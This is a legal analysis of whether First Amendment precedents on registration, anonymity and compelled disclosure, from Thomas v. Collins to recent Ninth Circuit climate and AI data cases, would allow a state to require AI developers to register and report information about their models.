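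The justices reversed 5–4. Texas had argued that the law was "a registration statute and nothing more", aimed at a business practice like selling insurance. Justice Wiley Rutledge answered that Thomas had come to Texas only to make a speech. A union president could hardly praise unions to workers before an election without seeming to invite them to join, so a speaker without a card would have to watch every word. Rutledge concluded that nobody should have to register before making a public speech in support of a lawful movement. He didn't rely on the risk that Texas would refuse a card, and he left open whether checking an applicant's good faith might give officials some discretion.

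He did allow for registration when a speaker also collects money or secures subscriptions. Justice Robert Jackson, whose vote was necessary for the majority, drew a similar line between speaking and practicing an occupation. He wrote that a state can forbid unlicensed people to practice medicine but cannot make it a crime to urge others to follow some school of medical thought. Justice Byron White later built on this distinction in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985).

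Justice Owen Roberts, dissenting for four justices, thought that Thomas had been recruiting for pay. He considered joining a union essentially a business transaction because new members took on financial obligations, and he noted that every state made doctors, bankers and insurance agents identify themselves. The card was free and available by mail, and he did not see how asking for a name and credentials curtailed anyone's speech. With one more vote, his view would have made registration requirements much safer from constitutional challenge. The majority also struck down the Texas requirement only as applied to Thomas.

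The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Watchtower v. Village of Stratton* (2002), a facial challenge that the village lost by eight votes to one. Stratton, an Ohio village of 278 people, made it a misdemeanor to go onto private property to promote any "cause" without a permit from the mayor's office. The permit was free, but applicants had to give their name, their addresses for the past five years, their organization and the homes they planned to visit, and they had to show the permit to any resident or police officer who asked. A group of Jehovah's Witnesses sued without applying, telling the trial court that asking a town for permission to preach would almost be an insult to God.

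Stratton's ordinance listed grounds for refusing a permit, including a violation of any state or federal law, but nobody could point to an application that the village had refused. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that even if the mayor's staff issued every permit promptly, automatically and without charge, it would be a "dramatic departure" from American tradition to make people get a permit before they could talk to their neighbors about public affairs. The decision therefore did not rest on the mayor's power to refuse.

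Stevens described three kinds of harm. People could not support a cause anonymously, because the village kept permit applications open to public inspection. People with strong religious or patriotic convictions might stay silent rather than ask for a permit. The permit requirement also blocked spontaneous speech. A resident who decided on a Sunday to cross the street and urge a neighbor to vote against the mayor would first need a permit from the mayor's office. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but called the patriotic objectors "crackpots" and gave their objections no weight.

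The ordinance also did little for the village's stated goals. Preventing fraud did not justify registering people who were not asking for money. Residents who disliked visitors could post a "No Solicitation" sign or close the door. A burglar could ask for directions without a permit, or could register under a false name because the village did not check identities. Stevens suggested that Stratton might have won if its ordinance had covered only commercial activity and requests for money.

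Chief Justice William Rehnquist dissented. He argued that the Court had approved such permits for sixty years, provided that officials had no discretion, and that registration would help the police find criminals who posed as canvassers. His main example was the murder of two professors in Hanover, New Hampshire, by teenagers who claimed to be conducting a survey, but the majority replied that Stratton's ordinance did not apply to surveys. Rehnquist's better point was that he could not tell which test the ordinance had failed. Stevens had expressly declined to choose a level of scrutiny because he thought the ordinance's breadth and poor fit were enough to strike it down. A lower court following *Watchtower* must therefore decide for itself how much each of those faults counted.

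### Names on leaflets and badges

A state can also take away a speaker's anonymity without keeping a register. Ohio required anyone who issued printed material designed to influence an election to put a name and address on it. In April 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a proposed school tax at a public meeting in Westerville. She had written them on her home computer and signed some of them only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". A school official who supported the tax warned her that the leaflets were illegal, but she handed out more the next evening. Months later, after voters had approved the tax, the same official complained to the state elections commission, which fined her $100.

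The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the fine by seven votes to two in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). Stevens, again writing for the majority, treated an author's name as part of a document's content, which the author may include or leave out. He noted that the *Federalist Papers* had argued for the Constitution under the name "Publius". He also reasoned that a private citizen's name and address would tell most readers little about whether to believe her leaflet.

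Ohio had a stronger argument about fraud, since false statements can do real damage during a campaign. But it already had laws against knowingly spreading them, and the naming rule also covered truthful leaflets, leaflets handed out months before a vote, and people who acted alone with their own modest resources. Stevens added that a "more limited identification requirement" might survive. Justice Clarence Thomas reached the same result because he believed that the First Amendment as originally understood protected anonymous political leaflets. In dissent, Scalia objected that the decision endangered a kind of election law that every state except California had in some form.

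The U.S. Supreme Court considered identification requirements again after *McIntyre* in *Buckley v. American Constitutional Law Foundation* (1999). Colorado required people who circulated petitions to put proposed laws on the ballot to be registered voters and to wear name badges. Sponsors also had to report each paid circulator's name and pay. Six justices rejected all three rules. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, joined by Justice Stephen Breyer, dissented in part but agreed that the badge rule failed strict scrutiny.

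The voter rule excluded at least 400,000 people who were eligible to vote but had not registered. Colorado pointed out that registering was very easy. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied that this did not help circulators who refused to register as a form of protest, as some had, according to testimony. The badge was objectionable because it revealed circulators' names while they were carrying petitions. A circulator who had promoted a hemp initiative testified that he had been harassed, and that people were afraid to carry petitions on volatile subjects with their names showing.

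Colorado already required each circulator to attach an affidavit with a name and address to the completed petition. The affidavit was a public record, but it identified circulators only after they had finished talking to voters. Ginsburg called this the kind of rule that *McIntyre* had left room for. She also approved of requiring sponsors to disclose their names and total spending on signatures, because voters had an interest in knowing whether rich groups were behind a proposal. She found that naming individual circulators and listing their pay added too little to justify the burden. An AI registry could follow the same division by recording the company and its owners without listing the engineers who trained the model.

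### Lobbyists, foreign agents and election advertising

Congress has had more success with rules requiring disclosure of who is paying for influence. The Federal Regulation of Lobbying Act of 1946 required paid lobbyists to register with officers of the House and Senate before they began work and to report what they received and spent, and Congress published the filings. The government prosecuted several people who had allegedly failed to comply while trying to influence legislation on farm prices, and in *United States v. Harriss* (1954) the Supreme Court upheld the statute by five votes to three.

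In United States v. Harriss (1954), Chief Justice Earl Warren first narrowed the Federal Regulation of Lobbying Act to cover only direct communication with members of Congress by people who raised or received money for that purpose, not general efforts to change public opinion. He then reasoned that legislators cannot judge the pressures on them unless they know who is hiring lobbyists and how much they are paying. The defendants argued that people might censor themselves for fear of violating the Act, but Warren thought that danger too remote to invalidate the narrowed version. The dissenters complained that he had rewritten a vague criminal law to save it.

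The lobbyists had to register before acting, just as Thomas did in Texas, and the Court still upheld the law. Warren's opinion focused on the value of the information and the small class of people affected, so it is not a considered ruling that Congress may delay speech until the speaker registers. But the case shows that a law requiring registration beforehand is not always unconstitutional.

Seven years later, the Supreme Court upheld a much harsher registration order by five votes to four in *Communist Party of United States v. Subversive Activities Control Board* (1961). A 1950 statute required organizations that a federal board found to be under Soviet direction to register and list their officers, members and finances. Justice Felix Frankfurter accepted that disclosure of membership can violate the freedom of association, but thought Congress could expose an organization that used secrecy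 to hide foreign control and attract people who would otherwise stay away.

Registration had severe consequences, including restrictions on members' jobs and travel, but Frankfurter would not consider most of them until the government enforced them. Justice Hugo Black wrote in dissent that if registration had been the only issue, he would have accepted at once that Congress could require every agent of a foreign principal to register. He objected because he thought the statute would make it impossible for the party to function. In *Albertson v. Subversive Activities Control Board* (1965), the Court held that the government could not force individual party members to register, because registering could incriminate them. The 1961 case is weak support for an ordinary business registry because it depended on a formal finding of hidden foreign control, and because *Albertson* left the scheme with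 little practical force.

*Meese v. Keene* (1987) concerned the Foreign Agents Registration Act. Barry Keene, a California state senator, wanted to show three films about nuclear war and acid rain, which the National Film Board of Canada was distributing through a registered agent. The Justice Department had classified the films as "political propaganda", so the agent had to file copies and attach a notice about their foreign source. Keene feared that voters would hold the classification against him. The Court ruled 5–3 for the government. Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, read the statutory term as neutral and observed that Congress had neither banned the films nor prevented Keene from adding his own explanation. Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, thought this ignored what most people understand by "propaganda". The case is sometimes cited for the validity of the whole Act, but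 Keene challenged only the term, not the agent's duty to register.

The disclosure ruling in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) better supports a modern registry. Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, wanted to advertise its film criticizing Hillary Clinton shortly before the 2008 presidential primaries. Federal law required the advertisements to name whoever was responsible for them. A group that spent more than $10,000 in a year on certain broadcasts mentioning candidates before an election also had to report its spending to the Federal Election Commission and name some donors. The Court struck down a ban on corporate election spending 5–4 but upheld the disclosure rules 8–1.

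Justice Anthony Kennedy reasoned that disclosure does not limit how much anyone may say, and that it helps voters decide how much weight to give a message. Citizens United could have sought an exemption by showing a reasonable probability that its donors would face threats or reprisals, but it had disclosed donors for years without offering evidence of any. Thomas dissented alone, citing people who were harassed after their donations to a California campaign against same-sex marriage became public. The Bill of Rights Institute's *Freedom of Petition* records that in *John Doe #1 v. Reed* (2010), the Court also let a state disclose voters' names after they had signed a referendum petition.

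### How exacting scrutiny works

The Supreme Court has used "exacting scrutiny" to mean two different tests. In *McIntyre*, Ohio had to show that its naming rule was narrowly tailored to an overriding interest, which is close to strict scrutiny. The more lenient test comes from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), a campaign finance case unrelated to the Colorado petition case that is also called *Buckley*. As the Court described it in 1999, the 1976 decision upheld disclosure rules because they were substantially related to important government interests. Justice Kennedy applied this test in *Citizens United*.

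*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) made the lenient version stricter. Charities that raise money in California must register with the state's attorney general and renew each year. The attorney general also required a copy of a federal tax form listing each charity's major donors by name and address. Nearly all of the roughly 60,000 annual renewals had to include this list. California promised to keep the lists confidential but had accidentally made almost 2,000 of them public on its website. Two conservative charities sued and presented evidence that people associated with them had received threats.

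The Court struck down the donor requirement on its face by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts agreed that California had an important interest in catching charity fraud, but noted that the trial judge had found no instance in which collecting the lists in advance had helped an investigation. Officials could use a subpoena or an audit letter to get a list when they needed one, so California was burdening tens of thousands of charities mainly for its own convenience. Promises of confidentiality reduced the burden but did not remove it.

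A court applying *Bonta* to a registry would go through roughly these steps:

1. Identify what the duty might discourage people from doing. California's demand might have discouraged donations, which involve the freedom of association.
2. Ask whether the government has an important reason for wanting the information. Governments usually get past this step.
3. Check that the information really serves that reason. Evidence that officials use it counts for more than a general claim that it might be useful.
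4. Compare the burden with less intrusive options. The government must have seriously considered whether it could manage with less.

The justices did not fully agree on when this test applies. Only Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett joined Roberts in saying that exacting scrutiny governs compelled disclosure generally. Thomas wanted strict scrutiny, while Justices Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch saw no need to choose because California lost under either test. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, objected that most donors had no reason to fear disclosure and that the Court should have protected only those who did. All six justices in the majority would still require the government to justify a demand that might discourage association, even if it keeps the information confidential.

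The ruling left California's basic registration system in place. The charities had challenged only the requirement to disclose their donor lists, and no justice suggested that a charity could refuse to tell the state its name. Further cases about compelled information determine what a government may ask for beyond a name.

In *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit considered a Maryland law that required websites to identify the buyers of political advertisements. The state passed the law after Russian operatives used social media to interfere in the 2016 election. Websites with at least 100,000 monthly visitors had to publish the buyer's identity and the price within 48 hours of the sale, and keep further records for the state to inspect. Several newspapers whose sites were covered sued.

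Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson, writing for a unanimous panel, upheld an order blocking the law as it applied to the newspapers. He reasoned that a campaign that has to disclose its own spending will usually speak anyway because it wants to win, but a publisher can avoid the law's requirements by refusing political advertisements, as Google had already done in Maryland. He also found that the law fit its purpose poorly, because the Russian operation had relied mostly on unpaid social media posts, which the law did not cover, and Maryland had no evidence of foreign advertisements on newspaper sites. Because the law failed exacting scrutiny, Wilkinson did not decide whether strict scrutiny should apply.

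This distinction could matter for hosted models. Requiring Tamarack, the hypothetical developer, to register itself resembles requiring a campaign to report its own spending. If the state also made Tamarack publish the name of every customer who used its model to write political material, Tamarack could cite *McManus*, because the requirement might lead it to ban political uses altogether. The argument would be less certain for a general-purpose software company than for a newspaper, because the court gave weight to the special dangers of regulating the press.

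### Comparing the cases

The table compares the cases. "Anonymity" refers to the people whose names the law exposed, who in some cases were donors or customers. The table describes the state's reason as the court assessed it, and dissenting judges often disputed that assessment.

| Case and result | Did speech have to wait? | Was anonymity lost? | Who saw the information? | Who had to comply? | State's reason |
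|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Thomas v. Collins*: struck down as applied | Yes, until the card arrived | Hardly, for a well-known union leader | Any worker who asked to see the card | Paid union organizers | Stopping impostors; too weak to restrict a speech |
| *McIntyre*: struck down | No | Yes | Every reader | Anyone issuing printed election material | Preventing fraud; rule far too broad |
| *American Constitutional Law Foundation*: badge struck down | No | Yes, during the conversation | Everyone the circulator met | Petition circulators | Catching misconduct; an affidavit was enough |
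| *Watchtower*: struck down | Yes, until the permit arrived | Yes | The public | Anyone promoting a cause at people's homes | Fraud, crime and privacy; poor fit |
| *Bonta*: donor lists struck down | Not usually | Yes, for donors | The state, apart from leaks | About 60,000 charities a year | Charity fraud; lists rarely useful in advance |
| *McManus*: blocked for newspapers | No | Yes, for advertisers | The public | Large sites selling political advertisements | Foreign interference; wrong target |
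| *Harriss*: upheld after narrowing | Yes, until registration | Yes | The public | Paid lobbyists dealing directly with Congress | Showing legislators who pays; strong |
| *Communist Party*: upheld | No | Yes, for members too | The public | Organizations found to be under Soviet control | Exposing hidden control; strong |
| *Keene*: upheld | No | Hardly; the agent had registered | The public | Agents distributing foreign political material | Informing audiences; sufficient |
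| *Citizens United*: disclosure upheld | No | Yes, for some donors | The public | Groups spending over $10,000 a year on certain broadcasts | Informing voters; sufficient |

No column predicts every result. A law that delays speech is at serious risk of being struck down, but *Harriss* shows that it can survive if it covers only a small class of people paid to influence officials. McIntyre and R. J. Thomas both won, although losing anonymity mattered enormously to McIntyre and hardly at all to Thomas. The government published the information in every case it won and lost in *Bonta* even though the lists were confidential, so public filing does not by itself make a law unconstitutional.

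The number and kind of people covered explains more. The governments that won had usually singled out people who were spending money or acting for someone else, and could say why those people's identities mattered. Stratton and Ohio, which lost, had covered ordinary residents who wanted to express their views. But coverage doesn't fully explain why California and Colorado also lost, since California's rule applied to charities and Colorado's applied to paid circulators, who were working for someone else. Both states had another way to get what they needed.

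Judges seldom deny that the state has a good reason for wanting information. They accepted that Stratton could fight fraud, that California could police charities and that Maryland could try to prevent Russian interference in elections. These governments lost because the information they demanded did little to help or because they demanded it from the wrong people. For an AI registry, the risk of a catastrophe would probably count as a sufficient interest, so the developer's lawyers would do better to ask the agency how knowing a company's name and address makes a catastrophe less likely. The agency could answer that it needs someone to call when a model causes harm and someone to serve with legal papers. Those purposes are limited, but they fit a requirement to provide only a name and address.

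### Is registration constitutionally safe?

A registration requirement can be an unconstitutional prior restraint even if no official can refuse an applicant, when the law makes it a crime to speak before registering. In *Watchtower*, the Court struck down a permit requirement even though Justice Stevens's opinion was willing to assume that no official would refuse or delay a permit. *Thomas v. Collins* supports the same conclusion.

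One could reply that an AI company with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue has little in common with a resident of Stratton. Suppose Tamarack sells its model under its own name, has a press office and has filed incorporation papers with the state. None of the three harms that Stevens described would be serious for it. It has no anonymity to lose, it does not have religious objections to a form in the way a missionary might, and a company rarely trains and releases a frontier model on impulse. Tamarack can also spare an employee for an afternoon to complete the form, while McIntyre had only her son and a friend to help with her leaflets.

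The cases support much of this reply. Stevens suggested that Stratton could regulate commercial visitors, and Rutledge thought that a state could register people who collect money or secure subscriptions. A company does something close to this when it sells access to a hosted model. Citizens United lost its challenge to disclosure rules partly because it had identified its donors for years without evidence of reprisals. *McIntyre* and *Watchtower* also emphasized individuals and groups with few resources, so their reasoning applies somewhat less strongly to a law that covers only large businesses.

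But a famous speaker can still win a challenge to registration, as R. J. Thomas did. Texas and his audience already knew who he was, and newspapers and unions had publicized his visit, so a short form would have revealed nothing new. Rutledge protected him because the state had made lawful speech conditional on registration. He did not ask whether the condition was onerous for a man with lawyers and a national union behind him. If releasing a model is speech, Tamarack could make the same argument against a registration required before release. The reply about large companies is much stronger against *Watchtower*'s concern for anonymity than against this argument.

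A court could distinguish *Thomas v. Collins* by treating the sale of a hosted model as a business transaction, which is how Roberts saw union membership. That distinction would be harder to maintain if Tamarack published its weights for free with a paper explaining how it had trained the model, because the registration rule would then determine when Tamarack could lawfully publish. Hadfield and colleagues' proposal to outlaw the deployment of unregistered models has this weakness.

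An ordinary registration duty avoids most of the problem. Because Tamarack's release would be lawful even without a filing, the rule is closer to the disclosure requirements the Court upheld in *Citizens United*. A challenger would have to find another burden, such as a demand for information the agency does not need. The safest version would allow filing shortly after release and set a threshold that excludes individuals and small groups. The agency should also be able to explain how it uses the names.

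A registry that covered everyone who publishes a model would be much more open to challenge. For example, a graduate student using a pseudonym might have to give her real name to a public register before releasing a small model trained to criticize her government. She would lose the anonymity that protected McIntyre and would have to postpone her release, as the Jehovah's Witnesses would have had to postpone their visits. If a court agreed that publishing the model was expression, she would have a strong as-applied challenge. Tamarack could try to use her situation to attack the whole registry, as the Jehovah's Witnesses relied on the interests of anonymous speakers although they did not mind giving their own names. After *Moody*, Tamarack would have to show that the registry covered enough people like her to outweigh the commercial developers for whom registering was no great burden.

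## What a registration form may demand beyond identity

An agency that knows only a developer's name and address cannot tell whether its next model is dangerous, so most registry proposals ask for more. Suppose a state's form asks Tamarack for five things:

1. its legal name, address and owners
2. the number of computing operations it used to train the model
3. the sources of its training data
4. its results on specified safety tests
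5. its own assessment of the risk that the model will cause a catastrophe

The legal risk to the registry generally rises as the form asks for opinions rather than facts. Courts have often let governments require companies to report facts about their own business, but they have blocked several laws that required companies to give opinions on contested subjects. Most of the recent cases come from California, and their names are easy to confuse because many name the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as the defendant.

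### Three Supreme Court cases on compelled facts

Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that compel speech. Governments have more room to regulate commercial speech, which the Supreme Court has described as speech that proposes a commercial transaction, such as an advertisement. Two tests apply to commercial speech.

The more lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised for clients injured by a contraceptive device and promised that they would owe no legal fees if they lost. He didn't mention that they might still owe court costs, and Ohio reprimanded him. The Court held that a state may make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the rule is reasonably related to the state's interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Zauderer had little constitutional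 interest in withholding a fact about his own terms. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) observes that most disclosure laws survive once a court decides to use this test.

The stricter test is the form of intermediate scrutiny that applies to commercial speech. It comes from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), in which the Court struck down New York's ban on advertising that promoted the use of electricity. The government must have a substantial interest, and its rule must directly advance that interest without being more extensive than necessary. New York had a substantial interest in saving energy, but its ban was too broad because it also covered advertisements for efficient appliances.

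The choice of test affects what a state has to prove. If a law made Tamarack publish the number of operations used to train a model, a state relying on *Zauderer* could argue that the figure gives customers a rough idea of the model's scale. Under *Central Hudson*, a judge would want evidence that the figure helps customers choose, and might ask why a range would not be enough.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited the lenient *Zauderer* test. California required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court refused, 5–4, to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services rather than the centers' own, and because abortion is a controversial topic. California also required unlicensed centers to say in their advertising that they had no license. The Court rejected this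 requirement too, although it concerned a plain fact about the centers' own business, because the state had shown only a hypothetical problem and the notice could drown out the advertisement. For example, a two-word billboard might have needed a 29-word notice in as many as 13 languages.

Writing for the majority, Justice Clarence Thomas added that the Court was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. Justice Stephen Breyer replied in dissent that the majority's reasoning could endanger much of securities and consumer protection law. Lower courts have since disagreed about how far *Zauderer* extends. Some judges apply it to a wide range of factual disclosures, while some companies argue that it covers only corrections to misleading advertising. Sokhansanj and Arnold call the companies' reading a minority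 position.

### When a report requires an opinion

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, considered a California law that required social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year. They had to state whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation, and how they moderated them, and the attorney general would publish the reports. The trial judge considered the required disclosures factual and applied *Zauderer*, but the appeals court applied strict scrutiny and held that the reporting rules were probably unconstitutional.

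A company could have complied by truthfully reporting that it had no definition of hate speech. The judges still thought the law made companies take positions on politically fraught subjects, in categories the state had chosen. They suggested that California could require companies to disclose their terms of service and existing moderation policies. California settled the case in 2025 and agreed not to enforce the reporting rules.

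In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), decided a few weeks before *X Corp.*, the same court blocked a rule that made online businesses report on the risks their products posed to children. The judges applied strict scrutiny in that case too, because the rule required businesses to give opinions on whether children might see harmful content. Much of that content was lawful expression by other people, so the state was in effect recruiting companies to judge it.

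Under these two cases, some safety questions are more open to challenge than others. A question about whether Tamarack's model spreads "harmful misinformation" would closely resemble the reports the court blocked. A question about whether the model helps people make pathogens concerns a physical danger that few people want to permit, although Tamarack could still object to having to predict it.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

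California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), in effect since January 1, 2026, requires developers that offer generative AI to the public in California to post a high-level summary of their training data. They must describe the data's general sources, its approximate size and how it serves the system's purpose, and disclose whether it includes copyrighted works, personal information or synthetic material.

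Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued three days before the law took effect. It claimed that California was violating the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments by compelling its speech, taking its trade secrets without compensation and enforcing a law too vague to follow, according to *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. The company asked for a preliminary injunction to stop enforcement during the case, which required it to show that it would probably win.

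Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal trial court for central California refused xAI's request on March 4, 2026. On the speech claim, he applied the Ninth Circuit's rule that a public disclosure requirement faces strict scrutiny unless it concerns commercial speech. He decided that AB 2013 probably concerns commercial speech, because the summaries could help people compare the models on the market. xAI cited a legislative analysis to argue that the law's real purpose was to root out bias in training data. Bernal replied that the cited passage reported a supporter's testimony, and that the statute did not require developers to say anything about bias.

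Bernal then chose *Central Hudson* over *Zauderer*, the other commercial speech test, which made California's position less secure. He seemed inclined to regard the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but thought the case too far from misleading advertising for *Zauderer*. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reproduces the passage in which he wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing" but not a likelihood. He warned that consumers' curiosity alone is generally not a substantial state interest, and said that more evidence might show whether California had other interests and whether the law went too far.

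The other claims also failed at this stage. Bernal thought the law was probably not too vague. xAI had described its trade secrets only in general terms, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. A developer would have a better case if it could identify a particular secret and explain how even a high-level summary would reveal it.

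Bernal's treatment of the speech claim is open to question. *Central Hudson* requires the government to justify its rule. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), a case about online pornography, the Supreme Court held that challengers are likely to succeed if the government has not met its burden of proof. If there was too little evidence to show whether AB 2013 went further than necessary, xAI could argue that this should have counted against California.

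xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and in May it described Bernal's decision as "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. California answered in July that the law gives consumers facts for choosing between products, which it called "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Three judges heard the appeal on November 18, 2026. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, wrote that they appeared skeptical of xAI's position and cited the court's recent decisions on drug prices and climate change. Judges' questions are weak evidence of how they will rule, but the decisions they cited do help California.

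The drug-price case, *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), concerned an Oregon law that makes drug companies report economic information about particular products. The Ninth Circuit treated these reports as commercial speech and reversed a ruling for the industry, without deciding whether *Zauderer* applied. Like Oregon's reports, AB 2013's summaries concern specific products that people can buy.

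### California's climate reports

The closest precedent for a catastrophic-risk report comes from two climate laws that California's governor signed in October 2023. One of them, SB 253, requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report three groups of greenhouse gas emissions each year. Scope 1 covers sources that a company owns or controls, such as boilers, and Scope 2 covers the production of the energy it buys. Scope 3, which companies were due to start reporting in 2027, covers suppliers, customers and other parts of the supply chain that the company does not control.

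SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change and what they are doing about them. The court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to the Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued over California's two climate disclosure laws, but in August 2025 a trial judge declined to block either one. Mondaq's *District Court Rejects First Amendment Challenge To California Climate Disclosure Requirements* (2025) reports that he applied *Zauderer* to the emissions figures. But he refused to exempt the laws from First Amendment review as securities regulation, because they covered private companies as well as companies that issue securities.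 That ruling would make it harder to defend an AI registry by claiming the special treatment that courts give to securities filings.

In *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, decided on November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld a lower court's refusal to block Scope 1 and 2 reporting but ruled against Scope 3 and SB 261. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the majority, considered Scope 1 and 2 figures commercial speech because they were facts about a company's own operations and mattered to investors. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes her comparison of them to "product warnings in capital markets". She found that the requirement probably passed intermediate scrutiny, so she did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied. California had studies showing that such mandatory reporting reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%.

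Scope 3 figures depend on what other businesses do. Nguyen thought they were too loosely connected to the reporting company's own transactions to be commercial speech, so she applied strict scrutiny. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have had to collect data from suppliers or rely on industry averages, and the majority doubted that either would be accurate enough. California also had no evidence that Scope 3 reporting would reduce emissions.

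The majority also applied strict scrutiny to SB 261, because the disclosures it required involved judgments and so were not commercial speech. Companies would have had to predict legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to decide how climate change should influence their strategy. The majority objected to the state making them do this on a politically contested subject, within a framework the state had chosen. SB 261 failed strict scrutiny because it was not narrowly tailored, since California could have encouraged voluntary reports or regulated emissions directly.

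Judge Mark Bennett would have blocked all of SB 253. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), he did not think emissions figures became commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful. If the Supreme Court adopted his view, even a question about computing operations could face strict scrutiny. xAI (2026) similarly argued in a March brief to the Supreme Court that the Ninth Circuit had radically expanded the category of commercial speech.

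The ruling in *Sanchez* is preliminary. The trial court still has to decide the merits and whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without Scope 3. The challengers or the state could seek further review, and the normal deadline for asking the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case is November 23. In a December 1 update, Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Narrows California Climate Disclosure Requirements* (2026) advised companies that had missed the November 10 deadline for Scope 1 and 2 reports to file anyway, because they could face fines of up to $500,000 a year.

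A catastrophic-risk report has a lot in common with an SB 261 report. Tamarack would have to predict events that have never happened, using methods that experts dispute, and AI risk, like climate risk, has become a political subject. But SB 261 concerned the effect of outside events on a company's finances, whereas Tamarack would be reporting on what its own product might do to other people. A state would have to rely heavily on this difference, which makes the report closer to a safety warning.

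The majority's suggestion of direct regulation also works less well for AI. California can limit a boiler's emissions without raising a First Amendment problem because emissions aren't speech. If releasing a model is speech, limiting releases could burden Tamarack more than requiring it to write a report.

### Compelled speech or product regulation?

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) is a free-speech group that supported X Corp. in its case against California. In *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*, FIRE objects to government-compelled speech, whether the speaker must state an opinion, a fact or "even just metadata". It accepts narrow exceptions, such as uncontroversial facts that prevent consumers from being deceived. In *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026), FIRE says broad AI laws raise serious concerns when they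 compel disclosures and interfere with editorial choices in designing a model. It would rather enforce existing laws against fraud, discrimination and other harms.

Many of FIRE's examples involve watermarks, disclaimers and warnings that accompany AI output. These can change a message or make an honest speaker look deceptive. Tamarack's form would not alter anything its users write, so the objection is weaker there. FIRE also cites a decision by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., that let regulators require country-of-origin labels on meat. That decision supports a broader exception than the one FIRE describes, because the court held that *Zauderer* is not limited to preventing deception.

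Supporters of AB 2013 argue that it is ordinary regulation of a commercial product. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which litigates for free speech, filed a brief in support of California in xAI's appeal. In *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built*, the institute argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products. S.T.O.P. (2026), a group that campaigns against surveillance, points out that xAI has already complied with the law without apparent harm to its business.

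The supporters have a good case that a form may demand facts and measurements. Governments have long made manufacturers test dangerous products and report the results, and Thomas's majority opinion in *NIFLA* did not question accepted safety warnings. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's requirement that shops warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. The warning was factual, even though scientists disagreed about how dangerous the radiation was.

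But the same court has sometimes treated scientific disagreement as a reason to reject a warning. *NAWG v. Rob Bonta* (2023) concerned California's cancer warnings for glyphosate, a common weedkiller. An international agency had called it probably carcinogenic, but American regulators had not. The judges held that the warnings failed intermediate scrutiny, partly because California could have told the public about the risk itself. This is a problem for any rule requiring Tamarack to label its model "dangerous" after a disputed test. Requiring it to report only the test, the settings and the score would be safer, because the company would not have to endorse the state's conclusion.

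The product-regulation view is least convincing for forecasts. King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California's SB 253 and SB 261* (2026) reports that Nguyen asked during argument in *Sanchez* whether the reporting duties were merely incidental to regulating conduct, but she later held that the First Amendment applied. Nuclear operators must file safety analyses, which contain many predictions, and regulators can defend that requirement as part of controlling a physical activity. Whether they could defend requiring Tamarack's risk assessment the same way depends on whether a court regards releasing a model as conduct or speech.

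### Filing in confidence

Confidential filing makes a registry easier to defend, but the First Amendment still applies. California lost *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* even though it had promised to keep donor lists private. The law in *NetChoice v. Bonta* also made the child-safety reports confidential, and the Ninth Circuit still applied strict scrutiny. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), by contrast, the D.C. Circuit rejected an investment manager's objection to reporting its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The court declined to decide whether the Commission could publish the holdings, because the Commission had not yet done so. The case may not help other agencies much, because judges are unusually generous to securities law.

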